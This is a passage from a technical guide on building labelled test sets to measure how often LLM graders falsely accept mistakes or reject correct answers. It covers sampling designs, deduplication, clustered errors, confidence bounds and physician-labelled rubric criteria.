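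Liu and colleagues also used a third label, "invalid", for responses that were cut off or endlessly repetitive and for questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. About 7% of the test set has this label. It keeps such questions from counting as a model's mistakes, but a builder measuring FAR and FRR should still leave them out.

VerifierBench uses expert time efficiently because people read only the responses that the checkers could not settle. It is good for comparing strong graders, but error rates measured on it are a poor guide to ordinary responses, since most of those never entered the set. The early checks also relied on agreement between three sizes of the same model, which may share misconceptions, and nobody read the responses that all three got wrong.

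### Reviewing what the graders dispute

Another correction method that takes little expert time is to have experts review only the items where several good graders all contradict the label. In Mahmud's results, all twelve models accepted one supposedly faulty module that turned out to be sound. All twelve also disagreed with the label on one module in the cleaned set, where he found a mismatch between the specification and the reference. Such disagreement is only a reason to recheck the item, because the same persuasive mistake can mislead every grader.

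Correcting labels only where graders disagree with them makes the graders look more accurate than they are. Experts will correct the labels that were wrong when the grader was right, but they will never see the responses on which both were wrong. For example, the grader and the label may both accept an olympiad solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. Whoever builds the test therefore also needs experts to check a random sample of the items on which the graders and the label agreed.

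The *VerifyBench* of Li, Li and colleagues (2025) is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Yan and colleagues. Two people labelled each of its 3,989 responses and a third reviewed the labels. Annotators then cross-checked 800 randomly chosen items, 200 from each of four sciences. Agreement ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 depending on the subject, so some verdicts remained doubtful even among careful readers who had the reference answers.

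### What forty expert hours can buy

Hard2Verify needed two and a half hours of expert time per response. At that rate, 40 hours yields 16 verdicts, a small part of a set of 1,000, but a builder can still learn a good deal by choosing the 16 responses well.

In the example from the start of the section, a program has labelled 1,000 responses incorrect, and the grader accepts 67 of them and rejects 933. The builder draws 12 at random from the 67 and four at random from the 933. Suppose the experts find that only three of the 12 accepted responses are really wrong, and that all four of the rejected ones are.

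| Grader's verdict | Responses | Checked by experts | Really wrong among those checked | Estimated number really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 67 | 12 | 3 | 17 |
| Rejects | 933 | 4 | 4 | 933 |

The checked responses represent the rest of their group, so about 17 of the 67 accepted responses (a quarter) count as real false acceptances. The corrected FAR is 17 / (17 + 933), or 1.8%, instead of 6.7%. Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. An easy measurement of every item sorts the items into groups, and a more laborious measurement of a random sample from each group corrects the result.

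The estimate is still rough. Three of the 12 accepted responses were really wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57% for that share. If the program's labels on the rejected responses are correct, the FAR is between 0.4% and 3.9%. The builder can't tell whether the grader is very good or only fairly good, but can conclude that the measured 6.7% was much too high.

Using all 16 verdicts on a random sample of the 1,000 would have been a waste, because the sample would include one of the 67 accepted responses on average, and none a third of the time.

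The experts checked only four rejected responses, which is too few to reveal anything but a very high error rate. If half of the rejected responses were correct, the experts would still find all four wrong 6% of the time, and if 5% were correct, they would usually find all four wrong. The FAR is not very sensitive to these labels. If one of the four had turned out correct, the estimated FAR would have risen only to 2.3%. But that result would also suggest that the grader had rejected more than 200 correct responses, which would be a serious warning about its FRR.

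Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many automatic labels with a few expert ones. In its basic form, the builder calculates the result from the automatic labels, has experts check a random sample, and subtracts the average error they find:

corrected estimate = average over all automatic labels − average of (automatic label − expert label) in the sample

Here the automatic value is 1 if the grader accepts a supposed mistake, and the expert value is 1 only if the response is also really wrong. The method works well when automatic labels are nearly always right, but in this example they are wrong for most of the responses the grader accepts. With 200 random checks, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if the builder ignored the automatic labels and counted real false acceptances in the sample. Sorting the responses by the grader's verdict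 first is better, because 200 checks would cover all 67 accepted responses and leave 133 for the rest.

Most disputes also take far less than two and a half hours to settle. Deciding whether an interval and an inequality mean the same thing may take three minutes, and at that rate a reviewer could make 800 checks in 40 hours. A builder should therefore sort disputes by the work they require, settle questions of notation first, and reserve slow reading for responses whose reasoning is in doubt.

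A builder comparing several graders can have the experts check a sample of the responses that at least one grader accepts, then use the same verdicts for every grader. A reliable FRR requires a similar check of the responses labelled correct, and 16 verdicts are too few for both checks. When most of the policy's answers will be wrong, measuring the FAR is the better use of the experts' time.

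## Sampling, filtering and removing duplicates

Once the labels are reliable, the builder has to choose which labelled responses to put in the test set. The builder may reasonably want the set both to represent the policy and to distinguish between good graders, but these aims conflict. A representative set contains each kind of mistake about as often as the policy makes it, and good graders may catch nearly all of these mistakes. To distinguish between good graders, the set has to consist largely of mistakes that some of them miss, which may be rare in training.

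### The case for each kind of set

A builder who wants to calculate anything about training needs error rates from a representative set. For instance, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a grader's error rates to work back from the share of responses it accepts to the share that are correct:

share correct = (share accepted − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

Suppose a grader accepts 30% of a policy's responses, rejects 5% of the correct ones and accepts 4% of the mistakes. The formula then gives a pass rate of 29%. If the builder had measured the FAR on unusually difficult mistakes and found 21%, the formula would give 12%. The formula also divides by J, so the correction is unstable for weak graders, which need a much larger labelled set.

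The reason to use a hard set is that comparing graders on it takes far fewer items. Suppose two graders accept 2% and 4% of a policy's mistakes. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a builder needs about 1,140 mistakes for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the same graders accept 20% and 40% of a set of harder mistakes, about 80 are enough. When experts have to read every response, the comparison may be possible only with the smaller number.

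The real saving is probably smaller, because random sets also benefit from comparing two models question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this when both models are tested on the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. By his formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference without requiring more questions.

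There is also some evidence that carefully chosen items lose their advantage over random ones as models improve. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of methods that pick a small part of a benchmark and predict the full score from it. None of them consistently beat a random subset once the model under test was more accurate than the models used to make the prediction. Builders of grader tests are often in this position, because they choose hard items using older graders and then test newer graders on them.

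### How many samples each question needs

Whichever set the builder prefers, the generator first has to make some mistakes. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, then k independent samples include both a correct and an incorrect response with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Pass rate on the question | 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
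| 80% | 59% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 99% | 4% | 8% | 28% | 47% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a question with a 5% pass rate has the same chances as one with a 95% pass rate. Eight samples are plenty for questions of medium difficulty, but they miss two thirds of the questions the generator gets right 95% of the time.

A builder who wants several mistakes per question needs more samples. With k samples and a pass rate of p, the expected number of mistakes is k(1 − p), so 32 samples at a pass rate of 95% give 1.6 mistakes on average, and four mistakes take about 80 samples. The number of samples needed per mistake rises further as the policy improves.

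The formula applies to single questions, so putting a model's average pass rate into it gives badly misleading results. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each of 24,998 mathematics questions eight times. The most lenient of four matching programs accepted 26% of the responses. If every question had that pass rate, 91% of the groups of eight would contain both accepted and rejected responses. Only 35% did, because the model got many questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. A builder should therefore run a pilot on a few hundred questions before deciding how many samples to buy.

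### Temperature, prompts and quotas

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Miller advises against lowering it just to make scores less noisy, and one of his examples shows how doing so would change a set of mistakes. A model answers true-or-false questions on which its pass rates are spread evenly between one third and one. At a temperature of 1, it gets 67% right, and 56% of its mistakes are on questions that it usually gets right. At zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it is right whenever its pass rate exceeds one half. Its score rises to 75%, and all the mistakes on questions that it usually gets right disappear.

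The safest sampling temperature is the one that training will use. A higher temperature produces more mistakes per sample, but some of them will be mistakes the policy would seldom make in training. For their published sets, Zhou and colleagues sampled at 0.7 by default and Xin at 0.9.

The instructions around the question should also match those used in training, and a single unusual prompt can affect the whole set. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for links between one model's errors on different questions. There were no detectable links when answers were drawn independently, but links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or a few-shot prompt (a fixed set of worked examples placed before each question). A builder can avoid this by using a new seed for every response and, if the policy will see varied examples in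 training, varying them in the test too.

Quotas guarantee enough items in each topic or level of difficulty to report a separate error rate. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took only 600 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems so that easy ones would not dominate. They measured difficulty as the average pass rate across all their generators and divided the questions into four equal groups. Graders accepted correct responses more often as questions became easier, but did not show a clear trend in how well they caught mistakes. Changing the difficulty quotas will therefore mostly change the FRR. The choice of generator has more influence on the FAR.

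The effect on the FRR can be very large. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader from the same work that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An FRR averaged over equal quotas doesn't describe any particular policy, because a real policy produces most of its correct responses on easy questions.

### What each filter does to the score

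The mixed-outcome filter keeps only questions with both correct and incorrect responses. JudgeBench needs it to form pairs, but a test of a grader that scores one response at a time doesn't, and the filter removes many of the mistakes that matter most in training. In Xin's totals, the program accepted 26% of responses and 65% of the groups had eight identical verdicts, so at least 43% of the groups must have been entirely rejected. The filter would discard these groups, which held at least 58% of all rejected responses. A single false acceptance on such questions also receives the largest advantage.

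Pass-rate cut-offs exclude more questions than the mixed-outcome filter. With 32 samples, a question with a true pass rate of 95% has an 81% chance of getting through the mixed-outcome filter but only a 7% chance of meeting the limits of 10% and 90% that Frick and colleagues normally applied. A question with a true pass rate of 5% has the same chances. The resulting FAR covers only questions that the generator answers inconsistently. A policy that faces many questions far beyond its ability may have a quite different FAR.

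Balancing correct and incorrect responses at random over the whole set leaves both error rates unchanged, but balancing within each question changes them because every question then counts equally. Suppose a policy answers one question correctly in 60 of 64 attempts and another in four of 64, and the grader rejects 0.6% of the correct responses to the first and 49% of those to the second. The grader's FRR is 3.6% over all 64 correct responses, but 25% over a balanced set with four correct responses from each question. Zhou and colleagues balanced their responses within each question, which suits their aim of comparing levels of difficulty but would not suit estimating the error rates for one policy.

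Selecting items that existing graders got wrong changes the score more than any other filter. The hard split of RTLReviewBench, the hardware benchmark, contains the 22 of 114 pairs on which at least six of the twelve reviewing models misjudged one of the two modules. The models' mean accuracy is 86% on the full benchmark and 67% on the hard split, so 19% of the pairs account for about 45% of the wrong verdicts. Mahmud describes the split as a target for future models, not an unbiased estimate for the twelve models used to select it.

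The selection is unfair to those twelve models because it consists of pairs they got wrong. Errors peculiar to them lower their scores, so a new model of equal ability would probably do better. Most of their errors were rejections of correct modules, as are most errors on the hard split. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that a grader can catch bugs.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied the effect of removing items that a chosen model, the adversary, found easy from tests of language understanding. Every model's score fell when the adversary was stronger. On two of the test sets, nearly all models scored between 35% and 45%, so close together that a few items could change the ranking. Models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary could also score unfairly low. The ranking was thus least trustworthy on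 some of the hardest sets, which weakens the main argument for making a set hard. Using several unrelated graders to choose the items should reduce the unfairness, but it won't widen a narrow range of scores.

### Weighting the results back to the policy

A builder can pursue both aims with one set by recording each response's probability of being selected, then weighting the response by the inverse of that probability in the analysis. Suppose a sample of the policy's responses includes 2,000 known mistakes, and an older grader accepts 100 of them. The builder keeps all 100 and adds 100 chosen at random from the other 1,900, so each randomly chosen mistake counts as 19. A new grader then gives the following results.

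| Older grader's verdict | Mistakes in the sample | Kept in the set | Weight | New grader accepts | Estimated acceptances in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected | 1,900 | 100 | 19 | 2 | 38 |

The unweighted FAR is 42 out of 200, or 21%. The weighted estimate for the policy is 78 out of 2,000, or 3.9%. These rates are close to the two that led to very different pass rates in the earlier example, but here both come from one grader and one set. The builder can use the 40% FAR on the hard half to compare strong graders and the 3.9% estimate to make training decisions.

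Statisticians call this a stratified Horvitz–Thompson estimate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that it is unbiased however the builder groups the items and sets the quotas, as long as the builder picks at least one item from every group and picks at random within each group. The builder can therefore set quotas by topic, difficulty or an older grader's verdict. Neyman allocation sets quotas efficiently by giving larger ones to groups that are larger or have more varied results.

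The 3.9% estimate of the overall FAR is unbiased but imprecise, because nearly half of it comes from two acceptances with a weight of 19 each. Two acceptances out of 100 are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 7%, which puts the overall FAR between about 2.6% and 8.6%. Adding more of the mistakes that the older grader caught would narrow this range.

Reweighting cannot correct for questions that a mixed-outcome filter or a pass-rate cut-off has removed, because their responses had no chance of selection. Sampling a small fraction of these questions and giving them large weights fixes this. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation* recommends giving every item a known, nonzero chance of selection, and tests what happens without this on a collection of user-rated conversations. In a 5% sample, the correlation between a conversation's selection and its rating was only 0.029. The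 resulting bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. By a standard formula, a correlation of that size in a 5% sample shifts an average by an eighth of a standard deviation, which is almost four percentage points for a true FAR of 10%.

### Repeated questions, repeated text and repeated errors

Duplicates waste expert time and make a set look larger than it is. They occur at three levels, and each needs a different method.

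The same question can enter a set several times because the builder sampled it repeatedly, used several generators or combined overlapping benchmarks. Matching identifiers from the original benchmark finds most duplicates, and comparing the texts while ignoring spacing and capitalization finds more. Finding translations and reworded versions requires comparing meaning, usually with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Mahmud kept one pair for each original design, which reduced 251 usable bugs from one source to 103. This simplifies the statistics but discards 148 real bugs. The alternative is to keep all 251, record which design each belongs to, and account for the repetition when calculating intervals.

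When a generator is confident, many of its responses to a question differ by only a few words. A common measure of overlap is the number of five-word sequences that two responses share, divided by the number that occur in either. For large sets, MinHash estimates this ratio without comparing every pair in full. Before comparing programs, a builder can rename all their variables in a standard way.

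Similar responses can have different labels. If two 100-word solutions differ in a single word near the middle, they share 91 of 101 distinct five-word sequences, an overlap of 90%. A builder who merges everything above 80% would treat them as copies, even if the changed word is a number that makes one of them wrong. Such pairs are among the most useful items for testing a grader because they differ only in the error. Builders should therefore look for duplicates only among responses with the same label.

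Duplicates are hardest to find when they make the same error in different words. For questions with short answers, grouping the mistakes on each question by their wrong final answer is a good approximation. The builder can group programs that return the same wrong outputs on the same tests. Proofs have no such shortcut, so somebody has to compare the first wrong step in each.

Adding generators still leaves many repeats, because different models often make the same mistakes. On a multiple-choice test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and finds a substantially higher rate for pairs of accurate models and for models that share a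 developer or a base architecture. A builder who wants variety therefore has reason to prefer generators from different developers.

Grouping by final answer can separate cases of the same misunderstanding that led to different numbers, or combine different misunderstandings that led to the same option when there are only a few. Ali also found that some models favour certain answer letters. When the order of the options changed, the pattern followed the letter instead of the content. The effect came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but with weak generators, shuffling the options is worthwhile before treating a shared wrong letter as a shared misunderstanding.

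After finding the repeats, a builder can save reading time by keeping one example of each error, but should also keep the count. Suppose 12 of the 16 mistakes in the cookie problem give one and a half cookies and the other four give half a cookie. A grader that accepts only the more common error has an FAR of 75% on the policy's responses, and one that accepts only the rarer error has 25%. On a set with one example of each, both would have an FAR of 50%. Weighting each example by its count restores the correct rates. Keeping two or three wordings of each common error is safer, since a grader may accept one and reject another.

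### Why 800 responses may count as 170

Even after removing copies, a builder cannot treat several responses to one question as independent evidence. A grader that misunderstands a question will probably misjudge many of the responses to it. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If a set has k responses per question and the grader's errors on them have a correlation of ρ, then

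effective number of responses = total number / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Xin estimated the correlation ρ among the eight responses in a group at 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. This gives a design effect of 4.71, so eight responses carry about as much information as 1.70 independent ones, and 800 responses to 100 questions carry about as much as 170 independent ones. A sample of 800 responses would provide more information if it covered more questions.

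| Questions | Responses per question | Equivalent number of independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 800 |
| 400 | 2 | 523 |
| 200 | 4 | 309 |
| 100 | 8 | 170 |
| 25 | 32 | 46 |

At this correlation, responses to one question are worth at most 1.9 independent ones, however many are collected. Taking many samples per question still helps to find mistakes on easy questions, but the builder should then keep one or two of them per question and spend the rest of the effort on other questions.

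The correlation of 0.53 is only a rough guide. It comes from programs that match answers, not from language-model graders, and Xin calculated it from the programs' verdicts without using the study's human labels. It varies with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with a unit in words to 0.69 for answers with square roots. An incomplete run with a larger model gave 0.66. Xin cautions that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. The cause matters for theories of how errors affect training, but an interval has to allow for the correlation whatever its cause.

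A builder who has the grader's results can calculate the effect directly. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of responses in the same group:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here n is the number of responses, s is the score on each one, s̄ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses in the same group. If errors tend to occur together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates such intervals from a table of results and also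 compares models on the same questions.

Asking the grader about the same response several times does not help much, because later verdicts mostly repeat the earlier ones, including their errors. When Mahmud had three commercial models judge each module five times, each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules.

### How many mistakes it takes to bound the FAR

Good graders make few false acceptances, so the usual 95% confidence interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval has zero width when a model makes no errors, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian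 one. For a grader that accepts three of 100 mistakes, the usual interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative values, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%.

If a grader accepts none of n mistakes, its FAR is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 60 mistakes, that bound is about 5%. In Mahmud's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of 114 bugs, which is compatible with a true FAR of up to 2.6%. Each miss raises the number of mistakes needed to establish the same bound.

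| False acceptances observed | Mistakes needed to bound the FAR at 5% | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 95 | 235 | 475 |
| 3 | 155 | 385 | 775 |

These numbers apply when mistakes are independent and drawn at random from those the policy makes. With eight mistakes per question and a correlation of 0.53, a builder would need about 280 mistakes from 35 questions to match 60 mistakes from 60 questions. A result with no misses contains no information about how misses cluster, so the builder has to get the correlation from another grader or an earlier test. Clustered standard errors don't help, because they are also zero when there are no misses. Bowyer and colleagues found them generally unreliable on small sets and suggest a Bayesian model in which each group has its own error rate.

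One mistake from each of 300 questions therefore bounds the FAR more tightly than ten from each of 30. If the builder picks each question's mistake at random and weights it by the number of mistakes the policy made on that question, the result also represents the policy's mistakes, although very uneven weights will widen the interval again.

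## Where the labels come from when a task has no answer key

Even with good sampling, a builder still needs a way to determine which responses are wrong. In mathematics and code, an answer key or a test suite can do this. But builders mostly use rubric graders for tasks that have neither, such as medical advice, financial analysis or research reports. The easiest mistakes to collect therefore come from the tasks where a rubric grader is least useful.

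One view is that a grader that does well on thousands of questions with answer keys should also do well on tasks without them, because spotting an error takes careful reading and knowledge of the subject in both cases. The opposing view is that a builder must test the grader on the tasks it will grade. Deciding whether a response "explains when to seek urgent care" means interpreting a criterion, and a grader that is good at algebra could still be bad at that.

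*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) is one source for the second view. Three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another language model's grades for the exam diverged substantially from the human examiners' grades. This is weak evidence against transfer, however, because the three models had not done well on the checkable multiple-choice part either. They scored 70 to 74 points on it, and the examiners expected more than 90.

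### What a grader has to know

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark, and had six models answer every question, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators labelled each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". They were given the reference answer, could not use chatbots, and had to mark a response incorrect if any part of it was wrong.

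All three annotators gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". For example, the data released with *No Free Labels* includes a conversation about the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio. One annotator marked GPT-4o's second answer incorrect, and the other two were not sure.

Five of the models then graded the remaining responses. The researchers knew which questions each grader had answered correctly itself, so they could compare its grading on those questions with its grading on the rest. The table gives Cohen's kappa between three of the graders and the experts, for responses graded one at a time.

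| Grader | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without an expert's reference, the graders did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. They did much better with one, which suggests that missing knowledge was the main problem, though those questions may simply be harder to grade.

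The reference has to be correct, but an expert does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa over the five graders was 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. Checking a model's answer is usually quicker than writing one, but someone has to check it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

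These results suggest that a good score on keyed questions should carry over to other questions the grader could answer itself, but a score in mathematics doesn't show whether it knows accounting rules. Newer models can surely answer more of these questions than GPT-4o, which got 68% of the finance questions right, but the problem remains for questions at the limit of a grader's knowledge. The finance questions were also designed to have unambiguous answers, so the study doesn't show how well graders interpret vaguer criteria.

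### Turning an answer key into criteria

A builder can still get some useful labels from an answer key. The simplest method is to hide the key from a rubric grader and ask it whether the response is correct, as JudgeBench does with other graders. This tests the grader's knowledge, but not how it will work in training.

Rewriting the key as a criterion comes closer to that. For the cookie problem, the criterion could be "States that each person eats 6 cookies". A program compares the final answer with the key and labels the criterion as met or not met. The grader then judges the same response using the prompt it will have in training. This test is easier because the criterion contains the answer, so the grader only has to find it in the text.

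Joining two facts makes the criterion more realistic. A response that says each person eats 6 cookies but never says that Beth bakes 96 fails the criterion "States that Beth bakes 96 cookies and that each person eats 6." In their training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common kind of wrongly awarded credit was for meeting only one part of such a criterion. It made up about a third of all wrongly awarded credit.

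Programs can also label some criteria for AI agents. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) has a rubric for how safely an agent uses its tools, and one criterion might be that the agent called a particular search tool. Programs check every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused a request, which a language model judges. A test builder could give the agent's log to a language-model grader without the programs' verdicts, then compare the grader's verdicts with them. This would test whether the grader can follow a long record of actions, but not whether it can judge the quality of advice.

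### Asking physicians about one criterion at a time

When no program can check a criterion, builders can ask experts. The largest test of this kind comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. A physician reads a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then marks the criterion as met or not met. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. Most combinations have two verdicts.

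The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that approved everything would have an accuracy of 77%. HealthBench instead uses macro F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight:

F1 for a verdict = 2 × correct uses of it / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

macro F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

A grader that approved everything would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, scored 0.71. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians.

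The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Given how often they marked criteria as met, chance would produce agreement on about 65%, so a kappa calculated from these totals is about 0.36. That makes "as good as a physician" a low standard. It is also a poor guide to how well a grader will work in training, because a policy can learn to exploit errors that the grader makes consistently. Physicians' errors matter less if they vary from person to person, since a builder can collect more verdicts and take the majority.

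More verdicts won't help much if the question is unclear. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A builder could reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the missing details, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

Macro F1 also hides how often a grader credits unmet criteria, the error that matters most here. Suppose 77% of criteria are met. A grader that credits 40% of the unmet criteria and rejects 10% of the met ones has a macro F1 of 0.76, and so does one that credits 15% of the unmet criteria and rejects 22% of the met ones. The first would reward far more mistakes, so a builder should also report the FAR and FRR per criterion.

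### Graders on medical criteria in 2026

Most recent medical benchmarks have kept HealthBench's method of checking graders. *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026) both use macro F1, and *LiveMedBench* compares its grader with two physicians on 50 randomly chosen cases.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. For each case, two physicians who had not worked on it read one commercial model's response and judged whether it met each criterion. A group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. The final set has 997 labelled criteria from 77 responses. Nobody planted errors in the responses, so the unmet criteria reflect the model's own mistakes.

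The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both judged (kappa 0.51). The team compared nine grader configurations with the final labels, using a balanced F1 score.

| Grader | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low thinking | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium thinking | 0.825 |
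| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.824 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low thinking | 0.820 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low thinking | 0.820 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 |

All nine graders scored higher than the 0.756 that the physicians scored against each other, but this doesn't mean the graders were better, because they were compared with settled labels while each physician was compared with another fallible physician. When two physicians disagree about a yes-or-no criterion, the final label must match one of them. So if the group didn't change the labels that physicians agreed on, the average physician matched the final label on about 88% of the shared criteria. That figure is biased in the physicians' favor, because their own verdicts helped determine the labels.

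The table also gives evidence on whether skill carries over from checkable tasks. In Subramanian's tests on JudgeBench, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score from 84% to 93%. Here, Hisada and colleagues found that graders did better without thinking, though the difference was tiny for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and only about three points for Qwen. A fairly small open model also matched Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest JudgeBench score in Subramanian's tests. The two studies used mostly different models, so this isn't a direct test of transfer. Still, a builder who chose a grader by its JudgeBench score could easily pay for ability that makes no difference on these criteria.

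*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used an existing set of 1,240 students' chemistry exam answers that people had graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human grades on 78.0% of 819 held-out judgments, and on 80.7% when its prompt included five graded examples. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, had reached 86.8% in earlier work after training on this task. The mistakes are real, but students made them, so the graders' error rates may not hold for a model's mistakes.

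### How good is good enough

Since experts disagree, a builder needs a rule for accepting a grader that doesn't agree with them perfectly. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) bases its rule on how well its own reviewers perform. Three senior physicians independently judged each criterion on responses by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and their majority vote became the label. To measure how well a physician does the same task, the researchers compared each reviewer with the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. This kept each reviewer's own vote out of the label used to judge them.

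The grader passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physician reviewers' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro F1 includes their mean. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because a grader tested on very few criteria has a wide interval, which may include the physicians' mean even if the grader is much worse. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a fixed minimum would avoid this.

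Teams preparing a training run often have far fewer labels. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions as search queries. They intended the method for financial services but ran their experiments on a public set of general-knowledge questions. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, based on whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, then checked that a language model using it ranked the rewrites in the same order as the experts. They left the experts' grades out of the rubric, but they checked it on the same rewrites they had used to develop it. A fresh sample would better show whether the rubric works on mistakes its writers had not seen.

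### Letting stronger models vote

A panel of stronger models can label thousands of criteria for a small fraction of what experts would cost. Defenders of this approach can also cite *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which warns that human annotations may not always be reliable ground truth and that judges trained on them inherit their biases.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as their panel, but said they did not treat it as ground truth. When compared with human graders in medicine and science, the three models had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81. Voting can remove errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all three share.

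A grader looks more accurate than it is when it shares the panel's errors. Suppose 1,000 criteria are unmet, and the panel wrongly labels 100 of them as met. The grader under test marks 150 of the 1,000 as met, including 80 of the panel's errors. Its true FAR is 15%, but the builder measures FAR only on the 900 criteria that the panel labelled as unmet. The grader marked 70 of those as met, so its measured FAR is 7.8%. FAR is probably understated most for a grader from the same model family as a panel member.

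Errors that the models don't share can also change scores substantially. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge reports by three AI research tools against 931 criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.53) and disagreed most often about critical analysis. Both ranked the tools in the same order, but Claude gave OpenAI's tool an average score of 0.62, while Gemini gave it 0.77. Without human labels, we can't tell which score was more accurate.

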